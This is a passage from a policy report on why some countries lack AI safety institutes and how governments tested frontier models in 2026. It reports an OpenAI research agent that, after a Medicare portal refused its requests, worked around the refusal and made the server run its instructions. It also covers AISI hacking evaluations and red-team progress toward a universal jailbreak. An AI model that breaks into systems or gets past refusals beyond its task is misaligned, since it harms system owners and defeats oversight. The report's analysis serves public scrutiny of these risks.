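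ACN also has representatives, without extra pay, on the governing bodies of these funds. The agency that inspects AI companies therefore has a say in funds that may own shares in some of them. Its knowledge of security is a good reason to include it, but if ACN ever asked for pre-release access to a foreign developer's model, the developer might hesitate to grant it to an agency that helps oversee investments in the developer's Italian competitors.

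## Switzerland and New Zealand: no institute outside the EU

The EU members without an institute could say that testing frontier models was the AI Office's job, but Switzerland and New Zealand could not. The Office does not act for either state, and neither has a market surveillance authority that could ask it to investigate a model. If EU law were the main reason wealthy democracies go without an institute, these two should have been among the first to found one.

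As far as public reporting shows, neither Switzerland nor New Zealand had founded or announced an AI safety institute by December 2026, though people in both countries were still calling for something similar. In *New Zealand academics call for AI office as fears grow*, Mitchell (2026) reported such a call on 15 September. In November, Swiss Green MP Gerhard Andrey wrote in Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt* that developers still largely tested their own models, and suggested which Swiss body should take over the testing.

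### The Swiss plan: a convention and sector laws

In February 2025 Switzerland's government, the Federal Council, decided to ratify the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The convention requires respect for human rights and prohibits discrimination, among other things. The government also decided to legislate sector by sector instead of passing a general AI act. According to the law firm Homburger's *Copyright in the Age of AI*, it aimed to use AI to benefit the country's economy and innovation.

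Albert Rösti, Switzerland's minister for communications, energy and transport, said in September 2026, "I simply don't want to stifle innovation" (Blick, *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen*, 2026). He thought too many rules could keep companies away from Switzerland, and he wanted companies to set their own standards for trustworthy AI beyond the convention.

Rösti also argued that Switzerland's institutions and direct democracy could absorb the risk without over-regulation. He thought it was a good sign that the large American companies were choosing to slow down, since a serious failure would ruin their reputations too. Neither argument is very reassuring about frontier models. Swiss voters can reject a law or demand a new one, but a campaign takes months or years, and voters would need to know what the models can do. The risk to companies' reputations did not prevent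 the attack on Hugging Face in July.

The legislation has moved slowly. datenrecht.ch's *Take-Aways (AI)* reproduces a parliamentary question asking the government why a proposal would take until the end of 2026 and why it was generally leaving out product safety and liability. In October 2026 officials were still preparing the draft for public consultation, according to PCtipp's *Neue parlamentarische Gruppe nimmt KI in den Fokus*. The draft is due to cover transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision. Of these, only supervision could include tests of frontier models, and it may turn out to mean checking how organisations use AI.

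In its reply of 14 May 2025, the government also said it expected the Federal Chancellery to clarify the departments' responsibilities by mid-2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Council announced 2026 objectives including artificial intelligence authority governance*, the government's objectives for 2026 included examining whether to expand a federal AI coordination office. Such an office could decide which department should deal with a dangerous model, but someone would still have to establish that the model was dangerous.

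### A public language model and the cybersecurity office

Switzerland has more of the expertise an institute would need than most states of its size. Its two federal technical universities, ETH in Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, built an open language model called Apertus. Anyone can inspect its training scripts and the individual fragments of text used to train it. According to Swissinfo, Apertus had been downloaded more than a million times, and the team planned to concentrate in 2026 on the features that mattered most to its users, mainly companies and research centres. Switzerland's other main public asset is the Alps supercomputer in Ticino.

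Building a model teaches things that testers need to know. Developers do not tell Britain's institute how they train the top models, whereas Swiss researchers can follow Apertus's training step by step and study, for instance, whether a change in training makes a safeguard easier to break. But Apertus is not a frontier model, so a reassuring result on it might not hold for a much more capable one. Having a public model also does not give the Swiss state access to other developers' models.

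The universities' joint body, the Swiss National AI Institute, does research and builds models. It is not a safety institute despite the similar name, because it has no mandate to test other developers' models for the government.

The Swiss Federal Office for Cybersecurity collects reports of cyber incidents and advises the public and the operators of critical infrastructure. Its work resembles that of the Dutch cybersecurity centre, and it sees attacks after someone has tried them. In a report on AI and cybersecurity on the Swiss Parliament's website, the Federal Council acknowledged that the country's energy and medical supply depended heavily on IT systems so complex that weaknesses were hard to detect in time. Frontier models are getting better at finding such weaknesses, so their current ability matters to the office. It could learn about this from developers or foreign agencies, or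 test the models itself if it had the staff.

Parliament has shown more interest in who owns AI infrastructure than in a testing body. In March 2026 the National Council, the lower house, followed the upper house in backing a motion for a sovereign Swiss digital infrastructure, which the federal government is to build with various partners. The Federal Council had opposed the motion, and the lower house's committee had approved it only by a very narrow majority, as Netzwoche's *Nationalrat will eine souveräne Schweizer KI-Infrastruktur* (2026) reported. The vote shows that parliament can push a reluctant government into spending on AI. By early December, it had held no comparable vote on a testing body.

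### The Geneva summit and the call for a test body

Switzerland will host the next international AI summit, the fifth in the series that began at Bletchley Park, in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Britain, South Korea, France and India hosted the first four, and by December 2026 all four countries had an institute or, in France's case, INESIA.

In a June 2025 paper, included in UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), the communications and foreign ministries listed five aims for the summit: to show off Swiss AI, mediate between rival powers, strengthen Geneva as a seat of international organisations, promote AI as a public good under international law, and encourage Swiss companies and public bodies to use it. They worried in particular that the UN's headquarters wanted to move digital policy from Geneva to New York. The government had not planned the summit around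 safety, and none of the five aims involved testing models.

The Federal Council approved the plan on condition that it needed no additional general federal funds. The ministries estimated the cost at about 5 million Swiss francs, compared with about 43 million for the British summit. The communications ministry would contribute 2 million and the foreign ministry about 1.4 million in staff and services, leaving a gap of about 2 million. By the time of a later progress report, cantons, companies, foundations and universities had promised 2.5 million. By August 2026 the estimated cost had risen to 6 million francs, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*, and the government promised that sponsors would have no undue influence.

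Companies can reasonably sponsor a conference, but an institute that evaluates their models could hardly accept their money. A Swiss institute would therefore need regular funding from the federal budget.

In July 2026 Rösti said it was up to the UN to propose minimal AI regulation, and that the industry should introduce a system to certify companies for good practice. He said he would regret it if the summit focused on the risks (cash.ch's *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung*). A certificate of good practice would not show what a company's latest model can do.

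Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA* reported that on 2 October members of all parliamentary groups in the lower house asked the government to put extreme risks at the centre of the summit and to seek verifiable results instead of declarations of intent. Schurter (2026), in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, described this as growing political pressure on a minister who wanted weak rules.

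By 13 November the government had rejected a motion by the Social Democrat Linda de Ventura and 14 others, who wanted the summit to start work on a binding treaty to control severe AI risks. Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reported that the government partly shared her concern. On 19 November it agreed to accept the cross-party motions but gave no reasons, according to cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*. The government may have found standards and testing easier to accept than a treaty, which would have had little effect unless the United States and China signed it.

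The cross-party motions would commit the government to three things:

- working at the summit towards internationally agreed minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models
- supporting the further development of an international network that ensures shared safety standards, independent evaluation and verification
- strengthening Swiss initiatives for technical infrastructure

The National Council had not yet voted on them, and a motion binds the government only if both houses pass it. The phrase "further development" suggests that the sponsors meant the existing network of safety institutes. Switzerland was not a member of that network at the end of 2025, and would be promoting independent evaluation abroad without an evaluator of its own.

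Andrey's column proposes filling this gap by making the National Test Institute for Cybersecurity (NTC) an independent test body for AI whose findings are recognized internationally. His model is the Spiez laboratory, which has this role for chemical and biological hazards. He thinks Switzerland can offer trustworthiness and a tradition of precision that the United States and China lack.

This was the closest thing to a proposal for a Swiss safety institute, and Andrey gave no cost for it. The NTC already exists and tests for security flaws, so RISE's objection in Sweden, that a new institute would take too long to build, would apply less here. But the NTC, like Italy's ACN, would need chemists and biologists, as well as people who study how models behave. Switzerland has both chemists and biologists at Spiez, which Andrey mentions only as an example to follow.

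### New Zealand's "light-touch" approach

New Zealand's cabinet chose a "light-touch" approach to AI in 2024, and the country's AI strategy of July 2025 kept that approach. The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment's summary, *New Zealand's Strategy for AI*, lists "light-touch, principles-based policy" as the first action. This policy is in line with the OECD's AI principles and is intended "to address regulatory uncertainty". The second action is guidance on responsible AI, to help businesses overcome their worries about ethics and complexity. The third is raising awareness among those who see little value in AI.

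Each action in New Zealand's AI strategy is meant to remove a reason for not using AI. Even ethics appears mainly as a worry that holds businesses back. The science minister asked a cabinet committee to approve the strategy in MBIE's *Going for Growth*, subtitled "Enabling AI uptake across the economy". *Advancing New Zealand towards a more prosperous, AI powered future*, an April 2025 draft by officials, cites industry research suggesting that generative AI could add NZ$76 billion to the economy by 2038, more than 15 per cent of GDP.

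The stated reasons, growth and certainty for business, explain the lack of new regulation better than the lack of an institute, because a body like Britain's does not regulate anyone and would not have added to the uncertainty. Ministers may never have considered an institute. Ali Knott, an AI researcher at Victoria University of Wellington, noted in *NZ's AI Strategy* that the government did not seem to be working on one.

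In the opinion piece *NZ’s approach to AI continues to favour slop over substance*, McGavin, Lensen and Mudgway (2026) wrote that the government ignored anything without the words "productivity" or "efficiency" in it. This is an exaggeration, since New Zealand's AI strategy includes guidance on responsible use, but they are right that the strategy prioritises productivity and efficiency.

The ministry states in its summary that norms on AI "are set internationally" and that New Zealand "has a seat and a voice at the table". New Zealand did not sign the Seoul statement and was not in the network of institutes at the end of 2025. Knott pointed out that it also missed the 2025 AI summit. McGavin and colleagues wrote that in 2026 it decided not to send an observer to a summit on military AI, although it had attended before.

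MBIE's *Concepts selected for AI Research Platform* describes an AI research platform worth up to NZ$70 million over seven years, which the New Zealand government expected to establish in July 2026. More than 100 concepts competed for the funding, and the ministry intended to fund only one. The platform is supposed to speed up innovation, strengthen partnerships and help high-tech businesses grow. It belongs to the new New Zealand Institute for Advanced Technology, which, like the similarly named Swiss institute, is not a safety institute. The platform could receive an average of NZ$10 million a year, more than the Swedish commission had wanted for running its whole institute.

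### What New Zealand's researchers and opposition asked for

In the second half of 2025, a group of New Zealand AI experts, including McGavin, Lensen and Mudgway, asked the government in an open letter to regulate AI and set up "some sort of responsible AI entity". Of the parties they contacted, only the Greens signed the letter. McGavin, Lensen and Mudgway cited survey findings that 81 per cent of New Zealanders thought AI regulation was necessary and only 34 per cent were willing to trust AI.

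They stressed chatbots that had encouraged teenagers to kill themselves, sexual images made without consent, and job losses, and mentioned "other AI safety risks" only briefly. Lensen also made a commercial argument. In The Spinoff's *If AI is about to upend everything, where's all the AI policy*, he said that New Zealand's trading partners all had some version of AI regulation, and that a country without any looked out of touch and harder to trust.

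The academics who spoke out in September 2026 wanted an AI office or institute. According to Mitchell, they doubted that a global pact to slow AI could succeed and preferred domestic oversight, clearer rules and a stronger voice abroad. Their concerns were deepfakes, discrimination and public trust, and a body with those priorities would look more like Spain's AESIA than Britain's institute. The legal scholar Alexander Gillespie was closer to the British view. His *Prioritise the greatest risks* (2026) offered three principles for New Zealand's position on global AI risk.

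On 9 September, as part of its programme for the 2026 election, New Zealand's opposition Labour Party promised an Office of AI within the prime minister's department to coordinate policy, develop standards and plan for changes to the workforce (FutureFive, *Labour promises to set up AI regulator, copyright rules if elected*, 2026). A senior minister would be responsible for AI, and a separate regulator would deal with online safety. The party's *AI in New Zealand's Interests* presents the plan as a way to keep a handful of technology companies from deciding how AI develops.

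Labour wanted to run the office with existing resources, much as Italy's parliament had done with its agencies. The office would give other governments a contact in Wellington, but it would not give New Zealand a laboratory, whichever party was in government.

### Other countries' tests in place of one's own

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, advises New Zealanders on the cyber-attack risks of frontier AI. On 23 June 2026, the NCSC and its partners in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, asked organisations to prepare for the cyber risks that frontier AI is creating (NCSC NZ's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action*).

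The call came from the cybersecurity agencies, not the safety institutes, so it is unclear whether officials in Wellington receive the test results of the British, American and Australian institutes or only the warnings that other agencies have drawn from them. New Zealand is the only member of the alliance that has not founded or announced an institute. Australia was the most recent to do so, in November 2025.

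The case for New Zealand continuing without an institute resembles the one for small EU states relying on the AI Office, since most tests would give the same results in Wellington as in London. The Five Eyes countries have shared intelligence for decades, so a partner could warn New Zealand quickly and in more detail than a public report would give. New Zealand could spend the money an institute would cost on protecting hospitals and power companies instead.

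New Zealand depends heavily on exports of milk and meat, and an outbreak of a serious livestock disease could close its markets very quickly. If a new AI model were unusually good at helping someone obtain and spread such a disease, nobody in New Zealand would have the job of testing for it. The British institute studies biological weapons, but its testers would probably begin with pathogens that kill people. New Zealand officials could ask it to test for livestock diseases too, but they would need to know enough to ask, and the institute would have to fit the request in among its own tests in the few weeks before the model's release.

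If the British institute does run the test and passes on a one-page summary, biosecurity officials in Wellington would want to know which version of the model was tested, whether its safeguards were switched on, and whether the developer has since fixed the problem. The British institute might not be free to tell them. A few specialists in Wellington could ask the right questions, judge the answers, and repeat part of the test on the public version of the model.

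Partners also change their priorities. The Trump administration has already changed the American body's mission, and it could decide to withhold test results as a commercial advantage. New Zealand might then find the British more willing to share, particularly since Burnham has offered to open his institute's expertise to other countries. New Zealand's Labour Party wants to align AI standards with Australia's, which suggests that a small New Zealand team could work inside the Australian institute. That would cost much less than a separate laboratory and might suit Australia, which would gain staff.

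Switzerland cannot rely on an alliance in this way. It is neutral and belongs to neither NATO nor the Five Eyes, so it would have to negotiate access to foreign findings case by case. Relying on American or British tests alone would also fit poorly with its wish to mediate between the great powers. Its neutrality makes a Swiss tester more useful to others, because governments that disagree about whether a model is dangerous would need a tester whose results both sides believed. Andrey's plan for the NTC is an attempt to supply one. A commentary on interest.co.nz made a similar case for New Zealand, citing the Christchurch Call, the country's campaign against online extremism after the 2019 mosque attacks, as proof that a small state can bring governments and technology companies together around shared standards. The Christchurch Call, however, required more diplomacy than engineering.

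## Australia: an institute announced eighteen months after Seoul

Australia, like Switzerland and New Zealand, could not leave oversight of frontier models to the EU's AI Office. Unlike them, it had signed the Seoul statement in May 2024 and joined the international network, but ministers did not announce an Australian AI Safety Institute until 25 November 2025.

### From a general AI law to an institute

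In the meantime, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources represented Australia abroad. According to *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a set of ministerial briefs the department released under freedom of information law, its officials were already tracking AI risks and working with foreign partners when ministers announced the institute. Australia was due at the network's next meeting, in San Diego, nine days after the announcement.

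For part of this period the government considered binding rules, proposing "mandatory guardrails" for AI and an economy-wide AI act in 2024. The Australian Academy of Science supported both and urged swift action, as it recalled in *To make AI work for Australia's interests*.

The National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 did not include the general act. In a reply to a Senate committee, the Australian Government (2026) wrote that established laws would remain the foundation for dealing with AI risks, and that it would review and adapt them. *Keep Australians safe* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources), the plan's safety chapter, lists reviews of copyright, healthcare and medical software.

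The institute was the main new element. Before the announcement, officials described it to ministers as "a key element of Australia's regulatory approach to AI". In February 2026 they told ministers that it would have no statutory powers and no enforcement role.

The governing Labor party had promised an institute before the last election, according to Startup Daily's *The Australian government is launching an AI safety institute* (2025), and Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025) traces calls for one to 2023. Ministers probably found it easy to wait because the department could take part in the network without an institute. They may also have expected the general law to settle who would oversee advanced models. After they dropped the law, a small institute let them act on safety without putting new duties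 on companies. These explanations are inferred from the order of events, because the government's published reasons cover the value of an institute but not the delay.

### A branch of the industry department

Although the institute is a branch of the department's Technology and Digital Policy Division, it counts as a dedicated institute because it has its own mandate, staff and budget. The Australian Government (2025) promised that the institute would carry out technical assessments and publish research.

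The department planned four teams:

- Emerging AI Risks follows new developments and the harms they cause.
- Technical AI Safety Evaluation tests advanced systems.
- AI Risk Advisory advises agencies and works with outside experts and the intelligence services.
- AI Regulatory Engagement handles requests from regulators and tracks whether they act on known risks.

Of the four, only one tests models. The institute does not advise the public. The National AI Centre, a separate body, turns the institute's findings into guidance for businesses.

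The Australian Government put the institute's funding at A$29.9 million when it published the national plan. The department's figure is A$29.8 million over the four financial years to June 2029, followed by A$7.9 million a year. The first four years average about A$7.5 million a year, less than a tenth of the British institute's yearly budget. But the funding after 2029 has no end date, so the institute should not have to seek new money every few years to survive.

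The department's February submission gives no headcount. At an assumed A$200,000 a year per employee, including overheads, A$7.5 million would pay for 37 people and leave nothing for computing. The institute hires under ordinary public service rules, and the department warned that procurement and recruitment would take several months. It still aimed to be running its own tests of frontier models by 30 April 2026, five months after the announcement.

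The institute's first known results are mostly agreements. On 25 May 2026 Britain's AI minister and his Australian counterpart, Andrew Charlton, signed a memorandum between their countries' institutes. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, the institutes will share information on frontier models and research findings, and may exchange staff. Australia's AI Safety Institute also reports memorandums with frontier AI companies and several joint tests with the network, which covered different languages and the risk that AI agents leak data or commit fraud. Some of those tests probably predate the institute, because the Australian department had taken part in the network from the start. These agreements and joint tests don't show how well the institute's own team can test a new model.

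### Regulators and the Signals Directorate

Australia's existing regulators enforce laws on privacy, consumer protection, online safety, workers' rights and discrimination. Most of these laws apply whatever technology a company uses. The Therapeutic Goods Administration oversees AI in medical device software. The institute gives these bodies technical information and can point out risks that none of them is handling, but it cannot require them to act.

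The first reports were less clear about this. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, wrote in November 2025 that the institute would ensure that AI companies complied with Australian law. *Australian Government to establish AI Safety Institute*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, was closer to the later briefs. It described the institute as a technical and coordination hub that would work alongside the regulators.

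The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, works on a much larger scale than the institute. It issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, 80 per cent more than the year before, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of 'unprecedented' AI threat* (2026). In its guidance on AI-enabled attacks, it advises boards to make a named executive accountable and to tolerate short outages so that staff can repair weaknesses faster.

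The directorate helps organisations withstand attacks, whoever or whatever carries them out. The institute studies the models themselves and uses the directorate as a technical partner. The government did not think most agencies needed to know much about the models. According to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, the Department of Home Affairs told agencies they did not need the most advanced models to stay protected and should carry out the directorate's recommendations. That was sound advice about defence, but it did not prepare agencies for an AI company's own test agent breaking into a government server.

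### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. The agent first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system.

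The portal refused some of the agent's requests, but the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

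The table uses Australian dates. The breach took place early on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach, after reviewing past tests and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the inbox where the public can report security flaws to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
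| 11 September | Services Australia finds the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, informs the Signals Directorate and takes the portal offline |
| 16 September | The Signals Directorate contacts OpenAI |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public; the government orders a review |

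The institute played no part in finding, confirming or stopping the breach. It learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email, almost by accident. On Saturday 19 September, someone in the office of the government services minister, Katy Gallagher, asked Services Australia's security chief whether the agency had involved the institute. He said it had not, because his team had concentrated on verifying and containing the breach. Gallagher's office suggested briefing the institute on the Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The institute's general manager, Kate Conroy, contacted the security chief soon afterwards.

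The institute took part in the review. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* list it among four bodies working with the prime minister's department, along with the Signals Directorate, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Services Australia. The Signals Directorate also helped with the separate forensic investigation, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

### Would an institute have made a difference?

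Up to 19 September, Australia fared about as well as a country with no institute would have. The institute heard of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI was responsible for most of that delay, because it told no one in Australia for the first 83 days, including about four weeks after its security team had recorded the breach. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in California in early September, about a week before the government received its first notification.

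No Australian body had a right to test the agent, since it ran on a non-public model in the company's internal research. Even with access, the institute would have had little time, because its testing was due to start only seven weeks before the breach. An institute founded soon after Seoul would have had two years to build relations with OpenAI, which might have called someone it knew instead of writing to a public inbox. A call would have saved some of the last nine days. Regular contact might also have prompted OpenAI to report sooner, but companies could decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents at all.

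The institute could have been more useful in explaining what the breach meant. Services Australia treated it as a fault in an old website, and on that view its "low impact" rating was reasonable. In a brief prepared for Gallagher on 18 September, the agency stated that the breach had no regulatory implications. Six days later the government ordered a review of whether Australian law was adequate for incidents involving AI. The agent's conduct was more worrying than the website fault, because it met a refusal during a routine research task and worked around it. A body that studies how models behave would probably have noticed this in the first email, but nobody forwarded it.

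That is a procedural failure and is easy to correct. Services Australia was not in the habit of reporting AI incidents to the institute, which was only a few months old and not yet an obvious place to call.

### Parliament and the new rules

In October OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. The duty would also bind their competitors, so supporting it put them at little competitive disadvantage. Their support still undercuts the argument that such a duty would drive developers away.

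OpenAI is unlikely to face consequences for the breach. The federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime (HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*).

On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. The government did not release the review's findings, so outsiders cannot see how the review assessed the institute's role. The government plans a new regulator that could evaluate models independently and impose large penalties, and it is considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent an AI system from causing harm. Companies that report in time are expected to receive some protection from penalties.

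Press coverage made the reporting duty sound more settled than it was. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the third recommendation, which is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Albanese went further, saying that national AI standards, due by the end of 2026, would set out how companies must notify the government. In September Charlton wanted to introduce a bill by the end of the year and pass it in early 2027, but by November the government planned to introduce it in 2027.

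The regulator's work would overlap with the institute's. If institute staff test models for the regulator, they may gain access that companies now grant voluntarily, but developers may also become more guarded with them, as Pralle and colleagues feared in Germany.

### Too small or too late

Before the breach, in March 2026, the legal scholars Bello y Villarino and Fraser described the government's AI safety plan as not much more than "a single dot point" (*Australia's official plan for AI safety*, 2026). The government had just scrapped its proposal for an advisory body of AI experts.

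The breach brought calls for more money and staff for the institute and the Office of AI, which the government created in July to oversee national standards. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said Australia had "no federal oversight of AI models". She wanted tests to cover the methods agents use as well as whether they complete their tasks. In July, the Academy of Science welcomed the Office of AI but thought Australia also needed its own computing power, researchers and specialised models, because a foreign government could cut off access to the best models.

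Charlton answered that the breach confirmed the government's priorities on AI safety, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, which cites the broadcaster ABC. He blamed OpenAI's report, which he said was late, incomplete and sent to the wrong place. He was right about the company, but his answer does not explain why the government's own institute heard so late, or address the institute's size. The government has responded to the breach mainly with plans for a regulator and new rules. As far as public reporting shows, the institute's budget has not changed since the breach.

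## Claude Mythos in 2026: who could test it and who could not

The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal ran on an internal OpenAI model that no government could have tested beforehand. The value of an institute is clearer in the case of Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that Dutch members of parliament asked about in April 2026. Anthropic let some public bodies examine it months before others, and the British institute published its results.

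### The first outside testers

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it from the public because it could quickly find and exploit serious security flaws. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic invited some organisations to use the model to repair important software before other models gained similar abilities. According to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, the first users were mainly American government agencies, companies and banks. Anthropic also let the British institute test the model.

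Some American agencies had to wait for access to new cyber models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies were still working to get federal agencies access on 28 April, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). There is less evidence about the American safety institute, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic has written that "the US government" tested the safeguards of a later model before release, but did not name the agency. The center probably took part, since testing models is its job.

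In April, British officials were also negotiating supervised access for British companies, especially in finance. Crowdfund Insider's *UK Government in Discussions with Anthropic for Limited Access to Claude Mythos* (2026) described Britain as the only country outside the United States to secure such an arrangement through its institute. Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea also had institutes, but there is no public sign that Anthropic gave them access to Mythos that spring. An institute was probably not enough to get access, and Britain's earlier work with Anthropic may have mattered more.

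The EU had no access to Mythos in April. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups urged the Commission to obtain it for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI was quicker to offer access. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, reported that George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led the talks for OpenAI, had offered the Commission access to the company's new model. OpenAI had also begun contacting member states.

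Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos around the time of a meeting with the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May. Bloomberg reported the offer on 1 June in *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). ENISA could not start work because the European side first had to create a framework for secure access, a source told Agence Europe (*Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). According to heise, the two sides also had to settle how much access Anthropic would get to EU systems when European bodies used the model.

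Neither Germany's Federal Office for Information Security nor the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre is publicly known to have tested any version of Mythos in 2026, though either might have had a private arrangement. The Dutch cabinet had advised against relying on such a model to find weaknesses, and the German government decided to found its institute a week after Bloomberg's report. NATO later joined Project Glasswing, so Italy, the Netherlands and other members could in principle have learned something through NATO, but it has not said publicly whether it shares its findings.

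### What the British tests measured

The British institute, AISI, has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. It reported two kinds of test in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In the first, "capture the flag", a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

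The second test was closer to a real attack. AISI built a simulated company network, called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker needs 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimated that this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

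The testers gave each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker who could afford more tokens could probably have done better. Mythos Preview failed on another simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack the industrial equipment.

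In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three successes to six on "The Last Ones" could easily be chance. The "Cooling Tower" result is stronger evidence of improvement because no model had completed that network before.

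Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says Mythos Preview had two versions. The early one was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. Project Glasswing's members received the stronger one, so AISI's first report probably understated the abilities of the model those companies had. All pre-release testing carries this risk, because developers often keep improving a model after they hand it over.

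The results also give mixed evidence on the Dutch ministers' suggestion that frontier models might be only slightly better than others at finding weaknesses. GPT-5.5's equal score supports it, since that model was widely available, but the newer Mythos version's results count against it. Tests on simulated networks may not reflect performance on real software, but the figures were public and the ministers could have used them.

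In AISI's tests, the simulated networks had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Public results and private knowledge

The programmer Simon Willison called AISI's report an independent analysis that supported Anthropic's claims (*Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, 2026). An independent check was valuable because Anthropic could gain attention and customers from being known for a dangerously capable model. Any ministry in Europe could read the report for free a week after the announcement.

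The British government knew some things earlier or in more detail. In February 2026 AISI estimated internally that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of 8 months. Length here means the time a human expert would need for a task that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. The post giving the February figure came out in May. By then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had both exceeded the trend and solved nearly all of the longest tasks in the institute's set, so AISI could no longer measure the two models precisely.

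The two posts omit transcripts of the attacks and what the institute told Anthropic or ministers. There is a good reason to withhold transcripts of successful attacks, since they could help criminals. A foreign agency that wanted to know which techniques had worked would have to ask the British.

Fable 5 is a better example of how little outsiders could learn. Anthropic released it to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, the same model with some of them removed, was for selected organisations. AISI had helped to test Fable's safeguards before release. The Stack reported that on 9 June the head of AISI's red team said its cyber experts had made "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak", a method that would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities. On 12 June Anthropic wrote that no tester had yet found one. Both statements could be true, but outsiders could not tell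 how close the testers were, whereas British ministers could ask their own staff at AISI.

### The June withdrawal

At 5.21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US Department of Commerce. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive required it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to US senators in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office, the company could not check its users' nationality in real time. It therefore switched off both models for everyone within hours.

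The directive did not detail the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company argued that the method had turned up only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. An American official gave a different reason in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), saying that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems. If so, no test result from an ally would have changed the decision, because Washington mainly wanted time to strengthen those systems.

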